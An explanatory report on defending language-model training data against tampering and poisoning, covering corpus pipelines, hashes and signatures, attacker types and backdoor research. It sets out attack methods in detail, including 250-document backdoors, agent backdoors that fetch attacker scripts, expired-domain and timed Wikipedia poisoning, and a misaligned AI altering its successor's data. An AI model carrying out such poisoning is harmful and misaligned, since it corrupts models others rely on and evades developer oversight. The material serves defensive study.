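# Protecting AI training data from tampering with multiple copies, access control and provenance records

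## How training data is stored and who can change it

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training software feeds it a body of text, called the training corpus, and adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. No programmer writes the rules that the finished model follows, so a saboteur can change its behaviour by altering the corpus, without touching any program code. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies, warns that "an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the logic". *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) notes that security tools can flag a malicious edit to the code of ordinary software, whereas a malicious edit to training data ends up spread through the model's learned behaviour, where it is hard to find.

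Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to make the trained model misbehave. For example, an attacker might want the model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase, and a few hundred documents can be enough. Tampering means changing stored data without authorisation, and it is one way to poison a model. Another is to publish a poisoned web page and wait for a crawler to collect it, which requires no break-in.

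### From a web page to a training job

The owner of a small website can change its page about the tides at any moment. So can the hosting company, anyone who steals the owner's password and, if the page takes comments, any visitor.

Many large corpora begin with Common Crawl, a foundation that copies billions of web pages and publishes the result most months. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages captured in two weeks. The tides page would be one of roughly 21,000 pages in one of 100,000 WARC files. A WARC file holds the raw page with its HTML tags, scripts and metadata, and a parallel set of WET files holds only the extracted text. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, a 2025 account of building an Arabic model, puts the WARC files from 2013 to 2024 at 5.9 petabytes and the WET files at 751 terabytes. Many teams start from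 the WET files because they are smaller. Common Crawl keeps the archive in one named storage bucket at Amazon. Its crawling software and some of its engineers must be able to write there, while everyone else gets download links. As an experiment, Common Crawl also placed its April 2026 crawl in a bucket at Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models.

The next steps vary by developer, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents them unusually fully for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The developers started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents. Filtering programs removed spam and adult sites, documents of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents in a new set of files. The engineers who run such a job can write to those files, and so can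 the account the job runs under. Anyone who can edit the filter's code or its list of blocked sites can also change the files indirectly. Banerjee and Aarne treat replacing a good filter with a worse one as a distinct attack, since it lets poisoned data through without anyone altering a stored document.

Deduplication comes next, because the same text appears on the web many times. The Olmo team removed exact copies, which left 12.8 billion documents, and then near-copies, which left 9.8 billion. They then removed long passages that recurred across the corpus and finished with 9.7 billion documents, or 36.5 terabytes of uncompressed text. From each cluster of near-copies they kept the most recently crawled one. This helps keep the text current, but if somebody republishes the tides page with one sentence changed, and the crawler reaches the new version last, the altered page can displace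 the original.

AI models are also used in these decisions. Ettinger and colleagues used two of Google's Gemma models to find academic PDFs containing private information. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens, reports fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen models into two filters for web documents. A filter model doesn't need write access to storage, since an ordinary program can act on its scores, but those scores still determine what the next set of files contains. Models also generate training data. After its main training stage, Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens, more than half of which came from sources that the team labels synthetic, much of it text that other models had generated or rewritten.

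Ai2 then sorted the surviving web documents into 480 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 20 quality levels. In the published version, *Dolma 3 Pool*, the tides page would be in a compressed file inside a folder named for its topic and quality level. The pool has six sources, but the repository holds only two of them, the web pages and the academic PDFs. It links to the other four, and for three of those the links lead to repositories under other organisations' accounts. Anyone who rebuilds the corpus from those links relies on accounts that Ai2 does not control.

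A sampling program drew the roughly 6 trillion tokens used for training from a pool of about 9 trillion, and it could repeat the highest-scoring web text up to seven times. A poisoned page that scored well could be repeated in the same way. Ai2 later released a training mix that its team describes as a reconstruction of what the program sampled during the training runs.

Tokenising splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The result is a long array of integers that training software can read quickly but people cannot read. Someone can edit the tokenised files without changing the text files, so checking the text will not detect the edit.

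A corpus of this size also has to be split into many files, called shards, so that many machines can work on it at once. The data can be split more than once before training. The Olmo team, for example, cut its web data into 32 shards for one deduplication step and 57 for another. The training job then reads the tokenised shards. It doesn't need to change them, but it can if the account that runs it has write permission.

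When an engineer asks an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands itself) to repair a filtering job, the agent can usually write wherever the engineer can, unless someone has given it an account with narrower permissions.

### How large a corpus is, and which copy counts

No developer can read all the data in a training corpus of billions of documents. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a public corpus of about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages. It fills some 50 terabytes, compressed, in about 3,000 files, so the average file is around 17 gigabytes. The raw web archives behind it came to 7.2 petabytes, more than a hundred times as much. Speakers of 23 languages inspected an average of 348 documents per language by hand, or about 8,000 of the corpus's roughly 29 billion documents. *K2-V2* (2025) reports a smaller web collection, with 6.4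 billion documents in about 9.4 terabytes.

Because the files are so large and have so many users, people make many copies of them. The canonical copy is the stored version that an organisation treats as authoritative. Engineers or training jobs read, and may change, working copies made from it. Purdue RCAC, a university computing centre, offers its researchers a typical local copy. It contains the extracted text of Common Crawl's January 2026 crawl, downloaded in March, in 100,000 files totalling 6.5 terabytes.

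*Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets* (Oepen, Bañón and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, companies and computing centres, stores its training data and controls access to it. In July 2025, the master collection on the LUMI supercomputer held five datasets and about 110 terabytes of compressed data. All LUMI users can read it, but only the few people who lead the project's data work have management rights. Two other computing centres had agreed to hold mirrors, which the partners wanted to update automatically.

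People other than the managers can also change the collection. Automated jobs fill the directory using scripts kept on GitHub, a code-hosting site, so anyone who can edit those scripts can affect what the jobs write. LUMI's system administrators can presumably change the collection too. The master collection was itself downloaded from other hosts, and organisations often use another organisation's working copy as their canonical copy. A change made upstream before the download therefore looks authentic when it arrives.

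### Integrity, hashes and signatures

Security engineers distinguish three properties of data: confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read it, availability means that its users can reach it when they need it, and integrity means that nobody has altered it without authority. Data can have one of these properties without another. Common Crawl's archive has no confidentiality, since anyone may download it, but its integrity matters for every model trained on it. A thief who copies a private corpus breaches its confidentiality but not its integrity. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity is the neglected one of the three, because availability gets attention when outages cost companies revenue, and confidentiality at least has a detailed framework for protecting model weights from theft.

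The basic tool for checking integrity is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. These begin 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello", which differs by a single bit. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, so if an engineer records a shard's hash on Monday and gets the same hash on Friday, the shard has not changed. A mismatch shows that something changed, but the cause could be an intruder, a failing disk or routine work. For example, OpenEuroLLM converts some datasets to another file format after download, so the original publisher's hashes no longer match the stored files.

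An intruder who can replace a shard may also be able to replace the hash recorded beside it. Digital signatures make this kind of tampering detectable. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Suppose a data engineer, Ana, signs the hash of shard 17. Anyone with her public key can confirm that the holder of her private key signed exactly that hash. An intruder can alter the shard and compute a new hash, but can't forge Ana's signature on it without stealing her private key. One signature can also cover a manifest, which lists every file with its hash. The NSA advises organisations to sign the original data, to have each later revision signed by the person who made it, and to use signature schemes that would withstand attack by a quantum computer.

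### Poisoned before storage or changed afterwards

Neither tool can show whether the text was sound in the first place. Suppose somebody adds a poisoned paragraph to the tides page a week before the crawl. The crawler copies it correctly, the filters let it through, and Ana signs the shard. Every later check succeeds on every copy. If the page was clean and an intruder instead edits the stored shard a month after Ana signed it, the first person to compare hashes will find the change.

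A developer has to judge the sources and content of incoming data to guard against poison already in it, which is difficult and never certain. Hashes, separately controlled copies, access rules and provenance records help protect the data from later changes, and a check can show definitively whether it has changed. NSA asks organisations that use other people's data to make sure that it is not compromised when it comes in and that nobody can compromise it afterwards.

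Banerjee and Aarne recount that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails. Checking the hashes of DeepSeek's stored files would not have detected it, because the text was already in the data when DeepSeek collected it.

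In the narrow sense, training data has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was stored, so a corpus that was poisoned before then can still have integrity. Official and policy writing sometimes blurs the distinction between unaltered and unpoisoned data by using "integrity" in a wider sense. The definition that NSA quotes includes trust in where the data came from, and Banerjee and Aarne count freedom from poisoning as part of training-data integrity.

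The tampering that hashes can detect also depends on which version of the data a developer treats as canonical. If it is the finished corpus, a sabotaged filter alters the data before it is hashed, and the hashes then protect the altered version. A developer who also keeps the raw captured data can run a trusted version of the filter on it and compare the output with the finished corpus. For a corpus like HPLT 3.0, that means storing petabytes instead of tens of terabytes.

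### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne list four kinds of attacker: states, insiders, misaligned AI systems and terrorist groups. They consider states the most likely to act. States have large budgets and know of unpublished software flaws, and they can break into networks, compromise suppliers, and deceive or recruit staff.

Insiders already have access to training data and know where monitoring is thin. One paper singles out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access as business need, but it also points to the junior engineers who handle training data every day.

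A misaligned AI system is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. If a company uses such a system for coding or research, the system has an insider's access and might alter its successor's training data to pass on its goals. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of early 2026 probably could not do this, but expected that models might be able to soon. Terrorist groups, with less money and skill, would mostly be limited to crude poisoning of public data. The list excludes criminals seeking money because ransomware and stolen model weights pay better.

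An outsider who can only publish text has to poison the data before the developer collects it, and cannot know whether the text will pass the filters and be sampled. An insider can read the filters and write poisoned text that passes them, or edit the stored files directly. Inside access matters even more for post-training data, the smaller sets of example answers and ratings that developers use to shape a model after it has learned from the main corpus, because most of this data is private. But where a company trains on its users' feedback, outsiders can prompt a model to give bad answers and then rate those answers with a thumbs up.

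## Why a single stored copy is a single point of compromise

Suppose a developer keeps its finished corpus in one storage bucket, and every training job reads from it. An intruder steals the password of a data engineer who can write to the bucket, then adds a few hundred documents to one shard. Unless someone has another copy of the shard or a record of its hash that the intruder couldn't reach, the developer can't check the shard against the original, and later training jobs will use the altered version.

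A single copy in this sense can occupy many disks. Cloud storage services usually keep several physical replicas of each file in case a disk fails, but when someone with the right password saves a new version, the service updates every replica to match.

The case against keeping a single copy of the training data rests on four claims, all of which need some qualification: one change to that copy affects every later training run, bypasses the filters, goes unnoticed and cannot be undone.

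### Reach, filters, detection and recovery

A developer usually trains several sizes of model on one corpus, restarts failed runs and reuses the data for the next generation, so one altered shard can reach many models. It would not reach a job that had already made its own tokenised working copy of the clean text, and a half-finished run may have read shard 17 before the change. Sampling may also leave out the poisoned documents. The intruder could avoid that risk by editing the tokenised training mix, but the edit would then reach only the models trained on that mix. No model learns from the altered file if each job checks every shard before reading it and halts when the shard doesn't match a trusted hash, meaning one recorded before the change and kept out of the intruder's reach.

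An attacker who can add documents after filtering has much less work to do. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated planting comments on web pages and estimated how many would end up in a training corpus. Filters like those behind Ai2's Dolma 3 kept only 5.5% of the pages whose extracted text included the comment. Allowing for pages without comment sections and for comments lost in text extraction, the overall chance of success was 0.13% per page. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, whereas someone who can write to the filtered files can add them directly.

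But pages with ordinary comments survived the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the poisoned pages weren't being removed because of their poison. An intruder who adds poison after the filtering stage is therefore mostly ensuring that it stays in the data, and avoids detection by doing so only if the poison is crude. For instance, some developers have AI models rewrite web text before training, and Graf and colleagues found that rewriting destroyed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

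Carefully designed poisoned data can pass much stricter checks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. Models fine-tuned on the rest, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still picked up the preference. None of the 11 data-level defences they tested reliably prevented this, even when they told the filtering model exactly how the attack worked. Rerunning filters on a stored corpus is therefore a poor substitute for checking its hashes.

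Tampering is hardest to notice when it creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, because ordinary tests don't contain the trigger. *PoisonForge* (2026) compared 12 models before and after poisoning 1% of their fine-tuning data. Across 36 benchmark comparisons, scores changed by an average of one percentage point, sometimes upwards. Changing the stored data can still leave other traces. The storage service may log the write, the file's modification date changes, and a colleague might notice that a shard has grown. These traces help only if somebody checks them and the intruder couldn't erase them. Audits of the finished model also detected the poison in some of Draganov and colleagues' tests, though they did worse when a password controlled the behaviour.

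A developer can detect tampering with a single stored copy by checking it against a trusted hash. A second copy under separate control would also reveal the change, but the developer would then have to work out which copy is clean.

Nobody can regenerate a file from its hash, so a developer who knows that shard 17 is bad and has no other copy can only drop it or rebuild it. Dropping one shard of public web text out of thousands may do little harm. Rebuilding it requires the original crawl, the same code and the same filter models, and the old hash can confirm the result only if it matches the original bit for bit. Neither option works well for user ratings or for a small set of answers that contractors wrote by hand, so the developer needs a second copy of such data. The developer also needs clean data to retrain any model that has already learned from the altered shard.

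### How small a change is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share an attacker controls, which made large models seem fairly safe because even 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus is a billion tokens.

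The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

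To measure this, the team added the trigger to 300 test prompts and calculated how much it raised the output's perplexity, a score of how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and learned the backdoor just as well.

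In a corpus like Olmo 3's, with 9.7 billion web documents, 250 poisoned documents would be one in 39 million. They would add a few megabytes to a shard of several gigabytes. An intruder who put them all in one shard might not succeed, though. In a side experiment, Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned documents when many were packed into the same training batch, so the intruder would depend on the training software to shuffle the data well.

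The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, however. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched the output to German. They also did not try complex behaviours, such as making an agent steal data only in certain settings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that the result makes such backdoors more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents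 could plant one in a frontier model.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to implant a harder behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents explained in ordinary prose that a certain trigger should be followed by a command to download and run a script from the attacker's server. When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned, about 500,000 documents, the backdoor survived all the clean post-training. The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. In a single run with the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the command appeared on 1.4%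 of prompts, whereas Souly and colleagues got a much stronger effect with a tenth as many documents.

Evidence is mixed on whether poisoning affects larger models more. In Hu and colleagues' tests with the file-path trigger, success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues poisoned models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, the larger models kept less of the effect, with under 15% remaining at 709 million parameters and about 40% at 65 million. Fine-tuning may remove a preference between companies more easily than a fixed command. None of these pretraining experiments went beyond 13 billion parameters, so they do not establish the trend at frontier scale.

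A few altered examples in post-training data can have a large effect. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the fine-tuning set held 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, about 90 examples, created a backdoor that worked on over 90% of prompts with the trigger. Later training on clean pairs of better and worse answers disabled this backdoor. The same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoor almost intact, so a developer can't rely on it to remove a backdoor that came from a poisoned shard.

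Other fine-tuning attacks needed more poisoned examples. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, planted a data-stealing backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter agent. Across 161 runs, they found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share of the training data, and that the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, held the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and the attack's success rate still ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used. Experiments that choose poisoned examples at random may therefore understate what a careful attacker could do.

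The constant-number rule fails for some attacks. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that became stronger when they added clean data, though it still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. Another copy of the model, trained on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. They attribute this to the contrast the clean lists provide, which lets the model tie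 the behaviour to the name.

Even a small mismatch in a corpus is therefore too important to ignore. Testing a suspicious batch by training a model on only that batch can also make it look safe when it isn't.

### Exposed credentials and insider interference

In July 2020, Microsoft researchers published image-recognition code on GitHub with a link for downloading the models. The link contained an access token, a string that gives certain rights to anyone who has it. The cloud security company Wiz followed the link in June 2023 and reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the token covered the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files. Anyone with the link could overwrite and delete the files as well as read them. In 2021, somebody had extended the token's expiry date to 2051.

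Microsoft cancelled the token two days after Wiz reported it. For nearly three years before that, any reader of a public page could have replaced models that other researchers were downloading. The file format could carry executable code, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to poison any data. Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that its own scanner had found the link but that the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. It said the leak exposed no customer data. Wiz and Microsoft reported no altered files, but neither described comparing the models with known good versions. Wiz also pointed out that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, kept no record of who created such tokens and logged their use only if the account's owner had turned logging on.

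The exposed tokens at Hugging Face come closer to the single-copy problem, because they gave access to datasets that many people train on. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how the security firm Lasso searched public code for tokens that developers had left there and found 1,681 that still worked. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, and 77 of those extended to organisations' accounts, including those of the publishers of the Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia models. Lasso also gained write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. Its researchers demonstrated their access by creating a new model repository in Meta's account. They reported no change to existing data, by themselves or anyone else, and many of the organisations revoked their tokens the same day.

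Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data written and rated by people, left dozens of project files in public Google Docs, some of which outsiders could edit, according to a Business Insider investigation relayed in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025). Scale AI said that it had disabled public sharing and was investigating. The reports give no sign that anyone had altered a file. But if an editable file contained instructions for raters, changing one sentence could have shifted thousands of ratings, and a hash of the finished ratings would not have revealed the change.

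In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously disrupting a research team's model training. The company said its commercial projects and large models were unaffected, and it did not report any change to stored training data.

### The missing confirmed case

A sceptic could fairly object that this evidence shows only unsecured access and laboratory attacks, and that nobody has publicly confirmed a large poisoning through a stored corpus. Banerjee and Aarne's example of a real-world attack, the DeepSeek incident, went through public code repositories. Even in the fictional attack that opens their report, spies use engineers' stolen credentials to study the company's filters, then plant their poison in public code.

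An intruder with internal access may also have easier options than editing data. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that if a company doesn't prevent people from swapping its deployed model, the simplest attack is to replace that model with a sabotaged one, which requires no data poisoning.

These points make it less likely that somebody has already carried out such an attack, but the lack of public reports is only weak evidence. To confirm an attack, a developer would have to compare the stored data with a trusted hash or an older copy, or happen to find the backdoor in a finished model and trace it back to a shard. The Forethought author suspects that frontier companies do not yet track all their training data in a tamper-proof way. A company without such records could be attacked and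 be unable to confirm it, and a company that did find an attack might prefer not to publish.

Some kinds of attack would probably have come to light anyway, because crude sabotage shows up in a model's performance and a frequently used backdoor leaves victims. The public record is least informative about intruders who add a few hundred documents and wait. Nobody knows how often this happens, and a developer that keeps one copy and no trusted hashes could not tell whether it had happened even to its own data.

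## Making the first copy from sources that can change

Trusted hashes and extra copies preserve whatever the first copy contained, including any poisoned data. A clean first copy is hard to get from the web, because its pages have millions of owners and can change between visits.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether a stranger with little money could reliably insert chosen content into a well-known dataset. Earlier research had mostly assumed that an attacker could change the data and studied the effects. The team found that anyone could insert content into datasets made up of links by taking over the linked websites, and into regular Wikipedia snapshots by editing articles at the right moment.

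### Lists of links

Many image datasets consist only of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. LAION-5B, for instance, lists five billion images, which would fill several hundred terabytes. Publishing only the list saves storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems. But a user who downloads the images two years later may get different content from what the publisher saw. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference "split-view poisoning".

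The simplest version uses lapsed domain names. When a website's owner stops paying for its name, anybody can buy it and serve new images at the old addresses. In 2022 the team looked up every domain in ten datasets and found that expired domains accounted for between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images, with the highest shares in the oldest datasets. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to collect.

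To learn whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests, returning error messages instead of images. They counted a download only when one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and at least half of its requests there were for images in the dataset. By this strict definition, they saw more than 800 downloads in six months and could have poisoned all of them.

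They also trained an image-recognition model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images for each target, or about one in 400,000. They left the captions alone, since someone who buys a domain can't edit them. For 60% of the targets, the model mislabeled a chosen picture the way the researchers intended. In a separate test, they got a safety filter to flag a harmless picture as obscene for 90% of the targets.

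Carlini and colleagues searched for signs that somebody had already used this attack and found none. In Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one sizable domain whose owner and images had both changed, and the new owner was serving advertisements.

A publisher can stop split-view poisoning by listing a cryptographic hash for each image, so the downloading program can discard any image that doesn't match. This works as long as the publisher computed the hash before the attacker took over the domain. The study's peer reviewers objected that the attack succeeds only where this standard protection is missing. The authors replied that it was missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. Two small face datasets did include hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

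After the researchers warned the publishers, six of the ten datasets offered hashes for their images. They also added an option to check hashes to the program that had made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Three more datasets then came out in 2023 without hashes.

The check discards a lot of data, which helps explain why people leave it off. Carlini and colleagues compared the original images from a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A user who required a match would have discarded 62% of the available images and kept a third of the original dataset. Ordinary websites had presumably resized, cropped or recompressed most of the other 1.8 million. The publishers of LAION-400M made their hashes optional because many users would rather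 have an accurate model than a secure one. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to an image, would keep more of the data, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

Text corpora built from Common Crawl are less exposed to this attack because Common Crawl distributes the captured pages themselves, so everyone who downloads a given archive gets the same text. A corpus is still exposed if it links to files that someone else controls, as Ai2's Dolma 3 Pool does for three of its six sources. Anyone rebuilding such a corpus needs hashes of the files the original developers used.

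### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site and offers complete snapshots instead. Snapshots of the English edition begin on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers undo about half of all bad edits within five minutes, so a bad edit made at a random moment rarely ends up in a snapshot. But the snapshot program copies the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, taking nearly a day, and the Wikimedia Foundation publishes its progress. Carlini and colleagues used the timing of one snapshot to predict when the program would reach each article in the next one, usually to within half an hour. An attacker could edit an article just before that moment, which the researchers call frontrunning poisoning. The snapshot would then keep the bad text even after a volunteer had removed it from the live site.

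They estimated the attack's success without making any edits, by combining the errors in their predictions with 18 months of records showing how quickly editors undo changes. They calculated that if an attacker made one well-timed edit to every English article, 6.5% of the edits would reach the snapshot. Nobody could edit on that scale, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses, but an attacker wouldn't need to. At the same success rate, about 3,800 edits would put 250 poisoned articles into the snapshot, and an attacker could retry the failures. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimate for the most vulnerable was 25.3%.

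One defence is to copy the articles in random order. An attacker then has to keep a bad edit in place for much longer to be sure that the program copies it. Carlini and colleagues put the average life of a bad edit at 2.5 hours. If the program spread its visits randomly over 24 hours, the chance of it copying an article while a bad edit was live would be about 2.5/24, so roughly 89.5% of articles would escape. Randomising requires almost no extra resources, but the 89.5% estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't use extra accounts to put the edit back. Comparing it with the 6.5% figure also wouldn't measure the benefit, because the team used cautious assumptions for the attack and a simple average for the defence.

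Delaying the snapshot would do more. Wikipedia could copy an article, hold the copy for a day and then apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors catch about 90% of bad edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes, so about a fifth as many would survive. The snapshot would be a day older, which hardly matters for training a model, but somebody would have to decide which editors to trust. Neither approach helps much with neglected articles, small language editions or edits that look reasonable to a human reader.

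In May 2025, the NSA still described split-view and frontrunning poisoning as viable threats and recommended much the same defences. But its figures came from Carlini and colleagues, so its guidance isn't independent evidence that the attacks are still as cheap or successful as they were in 2022 and 2023. Link lists without hashes have probably become easier to poison since then, because more of their domains have expired.

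### Agreement between sources or captures

An ordinary web crawl has no trusted editors and no earlier version that everyone accepts as clean. Carlini and colleagues suggest looking for consensus instead. For example, a developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to poison many sites instead of one. They did not test this, but NSA recommends it for web-crawled data.

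The drawback is that much valuable text appears in only one place. A rule that required three independent sources would keep a widely reprinted news story and discard the tides page. The rule would also have to run before deduplication, which removes the extra copies that the rule counts. Websites that agree may not be independent, since hundreds of sites can reprint one poisoned article, or an attacker can buy a hundred cheap domains. Consensus is better suited to checking a particular fact or caption than to deciding which documents to keep.

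A developer can also compare several captures of the same page. Two crawls a week apart would expose an edit that lasted an hour, and two crawlers on different networks might expose a site that shows different content to a crawler it recognises. Neither comparison helps if the page's owner shows everyone the same poisoned content for months.

Harmless changes are the main problem here too. Carlini and colleagues looked for past attacks by comparing the images in LAION-400M at its release in late 2021 with their own downloads from April and August 2022. They had no original image files, so they compared numerical summaries of what the images showed. Of about 400 million images, 175 million differed noticeably by April and 183 million by August. The researchers examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing that looked malicious.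 A developer who discarded every changed image would have lost more than two-fifths of the dataset within months, with no evidence that this removed any poison.

A less wasteful rule would be to use the older version when two captures disagree, or to wait until a new version has appeared in two crawls. Ai2 did roughly the opposite for Olmo 3, keeping the most recent of several near-identical pages. Some of the developer's data would be less current, and the developer would still accept any poisoned content that stayed online long enough.

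### How accurate a filter would have to be

When a poisoned page looks the same to every visitor, developers have to detect the poison from its content. Banerjee and Aarne calculated how much a filter would help, starting from the finding that 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor. At about 1,150 tokens each, those documents contain roughly 287,000 tokens. A filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text lets one token in a thousand through, so the attacker has to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. A 99% filter raises the requirement to only 29 million. In general, if an attacker needs *n* documents to survive and the filter catches a share *r* of the poisoned documents, the attacker must supply *n*/(1 − *r*).

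For scale, Banerjee and Aarne imagined a model with 5 trillion parameters and 20 tokens of training data for each. The attacker's 287 million tokens would be 0.00029% of its 100 trillion-token corpus.

The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough to poison a model almost 400 times as large as the biggest one in the original experiments. It also assumes that every poisoned document is equally likely to get past the filter, but an attacker who knows the filter may be able to write 250 documents that all pass, while one who doesn't may write thousands of similar documents and have them all removed.

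Whether a thousandfold increase would stop an attack depends on how the attacker publishes the text. An attacker could generate the 250,000 documents, containing 287 million tokens, by machine and post them on their own websites. Planting comments on other people's pages would be much harder. Graf and colleagues estimated a success rate of 0.13% per page. If a filter also removed 99.9% of the comments, independently of the losses already counted in that rate, the attacker would have to try about 190 million pages to get 250 comments through.

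Banerjee and Aarne also assumed that the filter never removes clean text, though they point out that real filters do. If it wrongly removed 0.1% of the 100 trillion tokens, the developer would lose 100 billion clean tokens, about 350 times as many as the poisoned tokens the filter caught. That loss may be acceptable, but nobody could read through the rejected text to find the attack.

### Data from vendors and crowds

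Post-training data often comes from vendors or crowd workers, and the developer usually has no second source to compare it with. NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that the data contains no known compromised material. But a vendor that hasn't noticed poisoned data can honestly sign such a certificate. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into stronger assurances, such as records of everyone who handled the data, which an outsider could audit.

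These datasets are small enough for a developer to examine every item, but filters can still perform badly on them. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack in which contributors submit examples that make the finished model leak private training data. The researchers mixed 100 such examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset and tried several anomaly detectors and an AI judge. Most configurations found none of the 100, and the best one missed more than half. The poisoned examples were hard to find because they looked like normal questions and answers on the right subject.

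### Data written by other models

The Phantom Transfer attack passes on a model's love of some target through its answers to ordinary questions. Before testing any defence, Draganov and colleagues deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns for the target, such as "British" or "Parliament" for the United Kingdom. They also deleted any answer in which an AI judge, reading it three times, detected the slightest favourable sentiment.

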